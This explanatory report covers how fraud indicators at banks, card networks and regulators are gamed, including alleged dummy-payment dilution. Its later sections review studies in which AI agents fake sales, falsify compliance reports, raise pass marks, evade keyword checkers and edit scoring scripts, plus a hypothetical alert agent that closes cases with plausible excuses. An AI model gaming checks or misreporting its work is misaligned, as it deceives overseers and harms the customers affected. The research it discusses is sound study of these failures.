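The program was meant to get money to businesses before they laid off their staff. Weeks of checking would have defeated that purpose, so the SBA relaxed its usual requirements. The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* argues that the guarantee left lenders no incentive to review risks carefully, that the government's message was to get the money out quickly, and that the SBA did little oversight itself.

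This is a strong argument against the people who designed the program, and Griffin and colleagues also criticise the program's weak verification requirements. But it is a less convincing defence of particular lenders. Banks worked under the same rules, fees and guarantee, yet fewer of their loans showed warning signs. The rules still required a good-faith review, which is hard to reconcile with approving a visibly pasted-together form.

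Online lenders did reach businesses that banks had neglected. Earlier research cited by Griffin and colleagues found that these lenders made more PPP loans in areas with fewer bank branches, lower incomes and larger minority populations. Future Nexus' *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program*, an industry response to the Griffin study, cites Federal Reserve figures showing that one in four Black-owned businesses applied through a fintech. Over 90% of large banks' PPP lending went to existing clients, compared with 30% for fintechs.

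The last comparison may explain part of the gap in warning signs. A bank that lends to a ten-year customer already knows the business exists, so it can approve the loan quickly with few new checks. An online lender needs to check a new borrower more thoroughly to be equally confident. Serving new borrowers is therefore a poor reason to remove the bank account link, although it reasonably explains a higher fraud rate.

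### Was it the automation or the fee?

Lenders with similar technology had different results, which suggests that automation was not the main cause. Two large online lenders had warning signs on more than 45% of their loans, according to the draft, while KTVZ reports that Square and Intuit had among the lowest rates of all lenders. Griffin and colleagues concluded that online lending itself did not appear to be the problem. They also cite mortgage research that found online lenders worked faster than banks and had fewer defaults.

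Software could easily have prevented some of Kabbage's errors. Kabbage approved $100,000 for a business that reported two employees, although the limit for two was $41,667. A rule that divided the loan by the number of employees would have caught this. Human review was not always careful either. Blueacorn, another company in the House investigation, told its reviewers to spend less than 30 seconds on each application, according to *US lawmakers say some fintechs failed to prevent obvious pandemic fraud*.

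Traditional banks earned the fee too, so it is not a complete explanation. They also had established customers, existing compliance departments and reputations to protect. Outside pressure also made a difference. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that Bluevine, an online lender, had significant fraud rates at first, but that its long-standing partners intervened and its fraud prevention improved. Several other banks told the subcommittee that they had no formal program to monitor their fintech partners, Banking Dive reports.

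Kabbage is the closest case to a comparison where the technology stayed the same and the incentive changed. It used the bank account link when it lent without the PPP guarantee, and dropped it from approvals once the government took the risk. However, application volume and urgency also changed that month. Kabbage's controls may also have been weak before the program, since its head of fraud had put the fraud rate on its existing products at 20%, compared with an industry average of 5%.

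The evidence fits the explanation that the fee gave lenders a reason to drop checks and automation let them do so on a very large scale. Seven analysts could not have approved $7 billion in small loans by hand. But we cannot tell from the program how much each factor contributed, because no group of lenders had to bear a large share of the losses.

Making lenders bear part of the losses would have changed which loans were profitable to approve. If a lender earns a 5% fee and bears a fraction r of the loss on a fraudulent loan, approval is profitable only if the probability of fraud is below 0.05 ÷ r. With a 20% share, the limit is 25%, which is also the fraud rate that Kabbage's head of fraud estimated. Sharing losses would also have led lenders to refuse honest applicants who had few records and looked risky, including some of the businesses that banks had turned away. For future programs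 that put speed first, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis instead recommended that the SBA review loans on a large scale before forgiving them.

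## What happens when a fraud rate is itself the rule?

The banks and lenders described so far mostly chose their own indicators, but sometimes an outside body chooses one and attaches consequences to it. In the EU, a payment firm with a low fraud rate may skip a security check. The card network Visa charges fees when a merchant's rate of fraud and disputes is too high. In the UK, a regulator published comparisons of how banks handled authorised scams, then required firms to refund most victims. All three schemes apply whether a firm relies on AI, fixed rules or human reviewers.

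### The EU exemption for low-risk payments

EU rules normally require customers to prove their identity in two ways when they pay online, for example with a password and a code from their phone. This is called strong customer authentication. A firm may skip it for a payment that meets three conditions, which the EU regulation sets out in its chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*. The firm's fraud rate for that type of payment must be at or below a reference rate, the amount must be within a matching limit, and the firm's real-time analysis must have found no warning signs, such as abnormal spending. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) gives the reference rates:

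| Largest payment that can skip the check | Card payments | Bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a bank handles online card payments worth €1 billion in a quarter, and €700,000 of that is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.07%, so it can skip the check on payments up to €100. If it cuts fraud to €600,000, or 0.06%, the limit rises to €250.

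The rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a fraud counts even if the firm later recovers the money, and an audit must verify the figures. But the rate combines payments that went through the security check with those that skipped it, so low fraud in the first group can offset high fraud in the second. If €900 million of the bank's payments go through the check and contain €180,000 of fraud, and the other €100 million skip it and contain €400,000, the overall rate is 0.058%. The bank qualifies for the €250 limit, although fraud among the payments that skipped the check is 0.4%, nearly seven times the reference rate.

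It is less clear whether authorised scams count. The calculation covers "unauthorised or fraudulent" payments, which could include a payment that a criminal tricked the customer into making. However, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) uses the same phrase for the data firms must record each quarter, and there it cites an article of EU law about the customer's consent. That suggests a narrower meaning, which would exclude authorised scams and so lower firms' rates, as in the worked example for June.

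A card payment involves the cardholder's bank and an acquirer, the firm that processes payments for the merchant. According to the European Banking Authority, only the firm that applies the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate. An acquirer with a low overall fraud rate can therefore apply the exemption to sales by a merchant with a lot of fraud, provided that the acquirer finds no warning signs in its analysis of each payment.

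Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a consultancy's comment on the draft rules, explained that a provider loses the exemption if it exceeds the rate for two consecutive quarters. It also pointed out that a provider can have many small frauds without exceeding a rate based on value.

A new Payment Services Regulation will change the law on liability more than it changes this exemption. The EU's institutions reached a provisional deal in November 2025, and MLex (2026) reported in May that the European Parliament's economic committee had approved it. In an interview published by Ifrim (2026) at the end of July, a payments lawyer said the texts were about to be adopted. Finologee, a software vendor, expected official publication in the second half of 2026, with most rules applying 21 months after the regulation enters into force. On that schedule, they would apply between about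 April and October 2028. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) gives an expected date in the first half of 2028.

Zammit and Savona report that the compromise text keeps strong customer authentication and clarifies its exemptions, including this one. The 2017 reference rates may still change, because the European Banking Authority has to rewrite the technical standards that contain them. PwC Legal says most of the new standards are due 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force.

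In a bigger change, a firm without appropriate fraud prevention will have to cover its customers' losses, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. If a fraudster initiates or alters a payment, the law will treat it as unauthorised and the firm will owe the full amount. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* adds that specific rules will apply to criminals who pose as a payment firm's employees. Depending on how the new standards define the fraud rate, this reclassification could raise a firm's rate even if fraud doesn't increase.

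### Visa's monitoring program

Visa counts payments instead of adding up their value. Its Acquirer Monitoring Program covers purchases in which the merchant never handles the card, mainly online sales. Visa (2025) gives the formula:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

One stolen-card purchase can count twice, once when the bank reports the fraud and again when the cardholder disputes the charge. An earlier version of the formula left out disputes about fraud, so a merchant's ratio could rise under the new version even if its sales and complaints stayed the same. When Visa added these disputes, it also raised the thresholds, as the payment processor Checkout.com explains in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

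| | From June 2025 | From January 2026 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant, "excessive" | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Acquirer, "above standard" | none | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The merchant thresholds in the table are for the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. They apply only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Visa began charging fees in October 2025. After a grace period for a first breach, a merchant above the threshold pays $8 for each fraud report or dispute.

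If an online shop has 100,000 settled payments, 1,000 fraud reports and 800 disputes in a month, its ratio is 1,800 ÷ 100,000, or 1.8%. That ratio was acceptable in March 2026 but excessive in April. The shop can get below 1.5% either by preventing 301 fraud reports or disputes, or by adding 20,001 harmless payments (1,800 ÷ 120,001 is just under 1.5%).

### Dummy payments and spare accounts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state of Florida accused Chargebacks911, a company that helped merchants contest chargebacks, of selling that second method. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023), the company also offered a service from 2013 to 2019 that used prepaid gift cards to run small payments, such as $1.95, through merchants' accounts. These were officially promotions, but a company manual gave their purpose as "to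 reduce or dilute the chargeback ratio".

The complaint quotes a 2016 email in which the chief executive told a client that the client needed 6,775 of these payments to reach a target ratio of 2.75%. At that ratio, 6,775 extra payments allow about 186 more chargebacks. In 2017 he worried that running too many small payments late in the month would alert a client's acquirers. More than 30 merchants used the service for over four million payments, and Chargebacks911 earned more than $6 million from it.

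Chargebacks911 typically charged $1 to $2 per dummy payment, so the shop in the example would pay at least $20,001 to get below 1.5%. That is more than Visa's fee for staying above the threshold, which would be 1,800 × $8, or $14,400. The shop might still buy the payments to protect its account, because acquirers can close the accounts of merchants with too many chargebacks, and a merchant without an account can't take cards. One of Chargebacks911's founders allegedly wrote that the service would "help guarantee" that a client's accounts stayed open.

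Dilution takes the fewest dummy payments when a merchant is just above the limit. To bring a ratio of 6% down to 1.5%, a merchant would need three dummy payments for every real one, which an acquirer would probably notice. AH Media, which sold skin cream, had a combined ratio above 6% over two years. According to the complaint, AH Media and a related company had more than 400 merchant accounts, registered to nearly 100 corporate entities. Another client, Apex Capital, used nearly 300 accounts.

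The FTC says fraudulent merchants spread sales in this way to keep taking cards as banks close their accounts, and to stop banks from linking the accounts to them. Splitting sales evenly does not change the ratio, but under Visa's current rules it can keep a merchant below the minimum count of 1,500 fraud reports and disputes. If the shop divides its sales equally between two accounts, each has 900, so neither reaches the minimum unless Visa or an acquirer connects them. The payments would still raise the acquirer's ratio, and acquirers have their own threshold, so the acquirer has a reason to look for linked accounts.

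A merchant can also lower its ratio legally by refunding customers early, because Visa doesn't count disputes settled through Visa's pre-dispute services. If the shop refunded 400 dissatisfied customers this way, its ratio would fall to 1.4%. Those customers would get their money back, which is a real improvement. But if the shop had misled them, it could keep misleading others, most of whom may never complain.

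The FTC announced that the defendants had agreed to a proposed court order that would stop them from working with certain high-risk clients. Finextra's *FTC bars Chargebacks911 from working with high risk clients* reports that the order would also ban techniques like the dummy payments, and that the defendants had to pay Florida $150,000 in penalties and costs, at most 2.5% of what the service allegedly earned. Chargebacks911 said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing. The service targeted older monitoring programs, but the formula in Visa's 2025 fact sheet sets no minimum value for a payment, so tiny payments can still lower a merchant's calculated rate.

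### Comparing banks in public

The UK tried publicity before it made refunds compulsory. In October 2023, the Payment Systems Regulator began publishing figures on how the fourteen largest banking groups handled authorised scams, along with some data on smaller firms that received the stolen money. Plenitude's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* reports that the smaller firms' fraud rates by value were 41 times those of the large groups.

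The comparisons seem to have had little effect on behaviour. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with competitors and did not consider them a main reason to invest in fraud prevention. The figures were also unlikely to have changed customers' choice of bank.

Such averages can depend heavily on which firms they include. Until 2024, many banks followed a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of the money customers lost to authorised scams. Other firms refunded 17% without TSB, a bank that had its own refund guarantee, and 48% with it.

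### Compulsory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund victims of authorised scams up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Before that, the firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. The regulator proposed a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after industry objections, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.

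A firm may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. The rules don't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or civil disputes, such as an argument with a builder over poor work.

Whether losses then fell depends on how the scams are dated. Frontier Economics sorted scams by when they happened and found that monthly losses over Faster Payments, the UK's main instant transfer system, averaged 21% less in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But UK Finance, the banks' trade association, maintains in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that reimbursement is not stopping fraud. Its data, as Seers reported for Reuters, show that losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

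UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the scam took place. If someone put money into a false investment in June 2023 and the bank settled the claim in March 2025, the loss appears in Frontier's figures for 2023 and in UK Finance's for 2025. Frontier could reconcile the two trends by sorting its data by claim date and leaving out investment scams. Counting by closing date mixes in scams from before the rules changed. Counting by the date of the scam misses those that victims have yet to discover, as UK Finance objected in its reply, and Frontier draws no conclusion about long-running scams.

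It is also uncertain how much of the fall the refund rules caused. They applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. It relied on surveys, interviews and the finding that losses fell most at firms that had started with the highest fraud rates, which had the most room to improve. Some of that pattern would also appear by chance, since a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. Frontier concludes that the rules caused at least part of the fall, but the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to them.

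Some criminals probably moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Frontier estimates that international scams rose by £39 million a year but can't tell how much of the increase the policy caused. If that increase is left out, the £73 million reduction exceeds the estimated £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration, for a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If Frontier adds £18 million to the reduction for scams that have not yet surfaced and attributes the whole international increase to the policy, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. It still considers a benefit likely, because scams would probably have grown without the policy.

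### Refund rates and rejected claims

Victims got back a larger share of their money, but the published shares differ widely:

| Source | Share refunded | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator (2026) | 88% | Claims that firms accepted as reimbursable, October 2024 to March 2026 |
| Frontier Economics | 65%, up from 54% | Authorised scams in Frontier's data, including some outside the rules |
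| UK Finance | 61% | All authorised scams in 2025 |

The regulator's percentage excludes rejected claims from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose firms receive claims worth £1,000,000, reject £300,000 of them and refund £616,000 of the remaining £700,000. The rate is 88%, and victims recover 62% of what they claimed. If the firms instead reject £400,000 and refund £528,000 of the remaining £600,000, the rate is still 88%, but victims recover only 53%.

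The share of claims that firms reject has risen. The table combines the regulator's totals with earlier ones from Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) and Plenitude's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The last two rows are differences between totals, so later revisions may have affected them slightly.

| Period | Claims | Accepted as reimbursable | Ruled out |
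|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 109,000 | 77,000 | 29% |
| April to September 2025 | 160,000 | 111,000 | 31% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 169,300 | 113,500 | 33% |

Few of these customers were refused a refund for carelessness. In the first quarter of 2026, firms turned down about 28,100 claims but cited a lack of caution in only about 1,700 of them. Most of the rest must have failed for other reasons, such as that the claim was a civil dispute or the rules didn't cover that type of payment.

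The increase doesn't show that firms were avoiding their duty, because as more people hear about refunds, more may claim for purchases that went wrong. *PSR confirms APP scam or civil dispute guidance* (Financial Institutions News, 2024) reports the regulator's warning that civil disputes and scams can look very similar. A builder who takes a deposit and never returns may be a fraudster or may have gone bankrupt. The firm deciding the claim saves money if it concludes that he went bankrupt.

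Refunds also depend on where the victim banks. Frontier Economics found refund rates from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms recorded their data differently. Customers of some firms lose more money to scams the rules don't cover, and firms differ in how strictly they judge a customer's caution.

### A ratio or a duty to pay

A firm has the strongest incentive to lower its EU or Visa ratio when it is near a threshold. A shop that cuts its Visa ratio from 1.0% to 0.5% saves nothing in fees, while one that cuts it from 1.51% to 1.49% drops below the merchant threshold and avoids the entire fee. A duty to refund victims has no such threshold, so a bank saves money each time it prevents a scam it would have had to refund.

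The denominator also determines how easily a firm can game a ratio. Small dummy payments can lower Visa's ratio, which is based on the number of payments, but would barely change the EU's, which is based on their total value. To reduce its EU rate from 0.07% to 0.06% without stopping any fraud, the bank in the earlier example would need about €167 million of extra payments, or more than 85 million payments of €1.95. A few thousand large, legitimate payments would have the same effect, so a bank could lower its EU rate by attracting wealthier customers.

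A duty to pay has no denominator, but it gives the firm a reason to contest claims. A bank's expected cost from approving a payment that might be a scam is

p × c × a × s × L

where p is the probability of a scam, c the chance that the victim claims, a the chance that the bank accepts the claim, s the bank's share of the refund and L the amount. Take a payment of £1,000 with a 5% chance of being a scam. Suppose 80% of victims claim, the bank accepts 70% of claims, and it pays half of each refund. These percentages are invented.

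| | Expected scam loss | Cost to the sending bank | Loss left with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £50 | £14 | £22 |
| Half as many scams | £25 | £7 | £11 |
| Half as many accepted claims | £50 | £7 | £36 |

The bank saves £7 whether it prevents half the scams or accepts half as many claims. Preventing scams halves the customer's loss, but rejecting more claims raises it by nearly two-thirds. These figures exclude what each option costs the bank. Prevention requires staff and software and may delay honest payments, though Frontier found limited evidence of serious harm from such delays. Rejecting claims can lead to regulatory action and to complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

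Refund rules also affect only the firms that must pay. Many scams begin on social media or by telephone, and UK Finance wants stronger duties for the companies that run those services. That argument serves the banks' interests, but Frontier heard similar concerns from some of the people it consulted. The regulator has called for more action from technology and telecoms companies too.

According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026. It has said that its proposals will include making firms apply the refund rules more consistently.

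## Can an AI model or agent learn to game the indicator?

At Bank of America, U.S. Bank and Kabbage, people chose the settings that affected the indicators, but metric gaming can also start in the software. If developers train a model on a reward that omits part of the loss, the model may learn to make decisions that score well but lose money. An AI agent may also find a shortcut during a task, such as altering a record to reach a target, even if nobody trained it on that task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls such a shortcut "deployment-time specification gaming" and reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn during training, though other researchers use the terms interchangeably. A bank can correct a faulty reward and retrain the model, but it has to check an agent's work to find a shortcut.

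### A reward calculated too early

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so as to receive more of it. Suppose a bank trains a model this way to approve or decline payments of £100. The bank earns a £1 fee on each payment it approves and loses the full £100 if the payment is fraudulent. For a payment with a 2% chance of fraud, the average result of approving is

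£1 − 0.02 × £100 = −£1

Declining costs nothing, so the model should decline. But suppose the bank calculates the reward after two weeks, when only 40% of frauds have surfaced. The average reward for approving is then

£1 − 0.02 × 0.40 × £100 = £0.20

The model learns to approve these payments. Over a million of them, the training records show a profit of £200,000, but the bank eventually loses £1 million. The learning method has correctly found the decision that earns the most reward. More data won't help, because every new batch of payments lacks the same 60% of frauds.

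The delay moves the point at which approval seems worthwhile. With a fee f, a payment of size L and a share s of frauds surfacing in time, the model approves if the probability of fraud p satisfies

p < f ÷ (s × L)

A model trained on complete labels declines payments with a fraud risk above 1%. With only 40% of the labels, that limit rises to 2.5%, so the model approves every payment with a risk between 1% and 2.5% at a loss. Ant International had 65.5% of its labels after 30 days, which would put the limit at about 1.5%. A model trained on those labels would correctly decline the payment in the example, but would still lose money on payments with a risk between 1% and 1.5%.

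If the bank knows what share of frauds has surfaced, it can divide the observed losses by that share. In the example, dividing the observed loss of £0.80 by 0.40 gives the true loss of £2. The correction works only if all kinds of fraud surface at about the same speed. Suppose half the payments are card purchases, where 70% of frauds surface within two weeks, and half are transfers to scammers' accounts, where 10% do. The average is still 40%. After the correction, approving a card purchase seems to lose £2.50 and approving a transfer seems to earn £0.50, although each loses £1. The model would decline the card purchases and approve the transfers, so the bank would let through the fraud that victims take longest to notice.

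### How published systems treat late losses

In *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud*, Mastercard researchers Vimal and Wadhwa (2021) list delayed fraud labels among the field's difficulties but leave them to future work. They trained and tested their model on two public datasets in which every payment already had a label, so their results do not cover late losses.

The model's reward has two parts. The first tracks the bank's income. Approving a legitimate payment adds 0.02 × log(amount), because a card issuer keeps close to 2% of a payment, and approving a fraudulent one subtracts log(amount). The second part rewards the model for a low fraud rate and a low share of legitimate payments declined over its last 4,000 decisions. The model therefore learns to improve two of the indicators a bank uses to judge its system. If fraud were discovered late, both parts of the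 reward would be too high.

The logarithm also makes a fraud of $10,000 count only twice as much as one of $100, so the model gets a larger reward for stopping three $100 frauds than for stopping one of $10,000. For amounts below one dollar the logarithm is negative, so the formula as printed rewards the model for approving a fraud of 50 cents, such as a payment criminals make to test a stolen card. The researchers' code may correct for this.

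Some payment decisions have no such delay. *Maximizing Success Rate of Payment Routing using Non-stationary Bandits* (2023) describes a system that chooses a gateway for each payment using a bandit method, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that treats each choice separately. The reward is whether the payment succeeds, and the simulation assumes the system knows this immediately. That simplification is reasonable for routing, since a gateway's chance of success hardly changes in 15 seconds. The same reward would be dangerous for a system that approves payments, because a completed fraud is also a successful payment.

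eBay's researchers dealt with late losses by waiting. The learner in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* trained on payments from February 2026, with chargebacks counted up to 1 September, so even the latest payment had six months to produce a dispute. The price of complete labels is old data, and a model trained this way knows nothing about frauds that began in the spring. The team tested it on payments from April to July. Those made on 31 July had only a month for disputes to arrive, so the July results probably count some fraud as legitimate for every model in the comparison.

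### A reward written by a language model

At eBay, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) wrote the reward as computer code, proposing ten versions in each of 40 rounds. The team trained a learner on each valid version and kept the one with the best precision on payments from March. Choosing the best of up to 400 candidates favours lucky ones, so the team tested the winner on later months that hadn't been used to choose it. The improvement wasn't just luck in March, because when the winner caught 80% of fraud value in those later months, 55% of the value it blocked was fraudulent, compared with 47% for eBay's production model.

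The team printed the winning code in full, so anyone can check which actions it rewards. When the learner trains on payments that eBay had blocked, the score cut-off for regular buyers is 0.70. But the code also adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 for blocking a payment before the card issuer authorises it, whatever the score. If a regular buyer's payment scores 0.60, which is below the cut-off, blocking it before authorisation gives a reward of 0.50. Letting it through gives 0.18 before authorisation and, if the score stays the same, 0.10 afterwards, for a total of 0.28. The learner therefore gets a larger reward for blocking the payment, even though its score is acceptable under the cut-off, and the same is true for scores down to about 0.52.

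The bonus had a sensible purpose, which was to stop more fraud early. It may do little harm, because eBay can set the final thresholds after training and the learner performed well on payments with known outcomes. But if the bonus does lead the learner to block honest buyers, eBay won't be able to detect this from chargebacks.

An older learner in the same tests, trained only on approved payments, had a different fault, in that it blocked most fraud too late. The designers wanted more than half of the fraud value it blocked to be stopped before authorisation. At the setting that caught 90% of fraud value, it stopped only 12.5% that early and the rest afterwards. It had better precision than the new learner at this setting in three of the four months, which the team attributes to the later blocking. This is a mild case because the fraud was still blocked, but precision alone would have made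 the older learner look better in those months.

### Training a model on society's rules

Regulations and card-network programs resemble the rewards used to train AI models, since they attach consequences to a formula and a threshold. Merchants and their advisers worked out for themselves that dummy payments lower a chargeback ratio. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to do well under a set of rules would find such loopholes without being asked to.

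SocioHack is a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations with a known loophole, such as US rules on drug patents, and removed the amendments that later closed it. One model read the rules and the scoring method and wrote a plan. A second model translated the plan into actions and calculated the outcome. The first model received a higher reward for plans that beat its earlier ones. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it, and training continued.

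The trained model's plans matched 61% of the historical amendments, meaning they exploited gaps that authorities later had to close. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of ten amendments. The traveller would book a flight with a connection, leave at the stopover, and carry only hand luggage so that no suitcase went on to the final destination.

It is less clear how much of this came from the training. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained version for the same number of plans, those plans matched 54% of the amendments. The model may have read about some of these loopholes, which had appeared in news reports and policy documents. In the 20 fictional rule systems, where the researchers had planted the loopholes, the trained model found 52% and sampling from the untrained version found 61%. The experiment is good evidence that language models will propose loopholes when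 told to maximise a score, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes this.

Two other results are relevant to how a bank or regulator might respond. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the number found. In longer runs, the added rules often banned particular wording but not the underlying method, and later plans used the same method in wording that complied. A merchant might similarly respond to a ban on dummy payments below $2 by making them $2.05. All of these results come from simulations that used written plans rather than agents that could act, so they do not measure how often a deployed system would violate the purpose of a rule.

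### Agents that take a shortcut

To see what agents do without special training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues put widely used models into eight situations in which a dishonest action would score well. Three of the situations involve coding or a command line, and five do not. The following are closest to office work:

| Situation | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| A sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter | Records a sale that doesn't qualify, such as a colleague's |
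| A customer service agent must send each customer a link for rating it | Leaves out the link more often for angry customers |
| A data-entry agent finds that the file for one task is empty | Invents an answer, knowing that the check looks only at the format |

An agent that withholds the rating link raises its average rating by keeping unfavourable ratings out of the data, just as a bank lowers its reported fraud rate by making complaints harder to file.

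Every leading model took the shortcut at least some of the time in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four models with versions of them given further reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The further training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a model from gaming in 10% of runs to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding situations and by 43% in the others, possibly because much of the training consisted of coding and mathematics. The models date mostly from 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them.

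*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to a bank's own work. It contains 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent has a performance target, a set of rules, and files and tools that let it break the rules to reach the target. Each scenario has one version that tells the agent it must ensure a result and another that only makes clear that the result is desirable. Four AI models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation.

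The rate of violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most of the 12 models were at or above 25%. Four scenarios concern finance:

| Scenario | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Financial audit that looks for fraud | 12 of 24 |
| Financial audit assistant | 9 of 24 |
| Money-laundering compliance monitoring | 4 of 24 |
| Automated investment adviser | 0 of 23 |

In the money-laundering scenario, the indicator was the share of activity reported as suspicious, and the client wanted it low. Some agents honestly reported a high share when a low one was only desirable, but manipulated the compliance report when the instructions made a low share a condition of keeping a contract. A caseload target at a bank creates the same pressure. With only two runs per model, four violations are too few to estimate how common the behaviour is.

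In an education scenario, at least 85% of students had to pass. A smaller model ran the assessment program, got a pass rate of 71% and left the result unchanged. A larger model from the same family read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried other values until the reported pass rate was 100%. A bank's managers do much the same when they adjust a threshold until the approval rate looks right.

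A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of older and newer models and found that the rate of violations fell in five and rose in four. The rate rose from 6% with GPT-5.1 to 21% with GPT-5.5. A bank that tests an agent and later changes the model behind it would have to repeat the tests.

### When the agent can edit the score

Banks may also use agents to build fraud models, which gives the agent a chance to change how its work is scored. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve three machine-learning models, one of which predicted credit risk. A script in the agent's working folder calculated the score. The researchers compared that score with one they calculated using an untouched copy of the script.

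The agents edited the scoring script in half of the runs. When the researchers scored every run with their own copy of it, the rate of successful tampering fell to zero. This protection lengthened the median run by about 25% to 31%.

The 50% rate calls for some caution. The experiment used two small open models and two agent designs, with equal numbers of runs, and the rate was 0.5 for both models. The rate would be the same if one design always edited the script and the other never did. In that case, it would reveal more about that design than about AI agents in general. The experiment also counted every edit as an attempt, whatever the reason for it. The finding about the protection is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how often agents try.

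A score can be a poor measure of fraud detection even if the agent cannot alter the scoring script. If the labels omit unreported fraud, the agent can raise the measured detection rate by building a model that misses the same frauds.

### An agent that decides on alerts

The Paypers reports that by late 2026, Starling Bank in the UK had deployed an agent that investigates alerts from the bank's transaction monitoring and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. In an ordinary team, an analyst collects the customer's identity documents, account history, login records and earlier alerts, writes down the reasons for a decision, and closes the alert, passes it on or files a report with the National Crime Agency. Starling's agent investigates, writes the record and decides in one pass. It is part of the bank's central software, so it can read account data directly.

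Starling has not disclosed how many alerts the agent handles, its false-positive rate, how long investigations took before the agent was introduced, or how much of its work people review. It also hasn't said whether the agent runs on another company's language model. The extent of human review is the most important missing detail because the agent works so fast. One copy running without a break could decide about 5,000 alerts a day. Checking 5% of those decisions, at half an hour each, would take 16 full-time reviewers.

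Starling's earlier record makes these gaps more important. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank about €34 million for failings in its financial crime controls between 2019 and 2023. The failings included having no management information on the number of sanctions alerts and no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening. Those findings concern older systems and are not evidence of a fault in the agent.

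Any bank that uses such an agent will be tempted to judge it by the indicators the bank already has. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts, of which 500 deserve a report. The table uses invented figures to compare an agent that investigates properly with one that closes all but the most obvious alerts and writes a plausible reason for each closure.

| | Agent that investigates | Agent that closes too much |
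|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent on to a person | 1,000 | 300 |
| Alerts sent on that deserve a report | 450 | 240 |
| Precision of alerts sent on | 45% | 80% |
| Closed alerts with a written reason | 100% | 100% |
| Backlog | none | none |
| Correct decisions | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Alerts closed that deserved a report | 50 | 260 |

The second agent is better or equal on every indicator except the number of reportable alerts it wrongly closed, and the bank knows that number only if someone reinvestigates the closed alerts. Even its share of correct decisions is higher, because most alerts are harmless. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts would be right 95% of the time, send less work to the investigators and cost less per alert. The triage system at Community Federal Savings Bank, which reportedly closed a very high percentage of alerts automatically, could have produced similar figures without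 an AI agent.

Written reasons offer limited protection against gaming, because an agent can write "transfers consistent with the customer's salary" without looking at the salary. Such a note proves little unless someone compares it with the account. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to flag legal risks in contracts, but a checking program rejected reports that contained terms such as "high risk" and "penalties". The agent wrote "elevated concern" and "sanctions" instead, and its report passed. If a bank trained an agent on the approval of reviewers who read only the notes, it would reward convincing notes even when the agent had not checked the account.

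### Do the results carry over to a bank?

None of these experiments used a bank's live alerts, so they cannot show whether any bank's agent has gamed its indicators. Outsiders can't check this from Starling's disclosures either. A bank could also miss gaming by its own agent, because an agent that wrongly closed alerts would make the department's figures look better.

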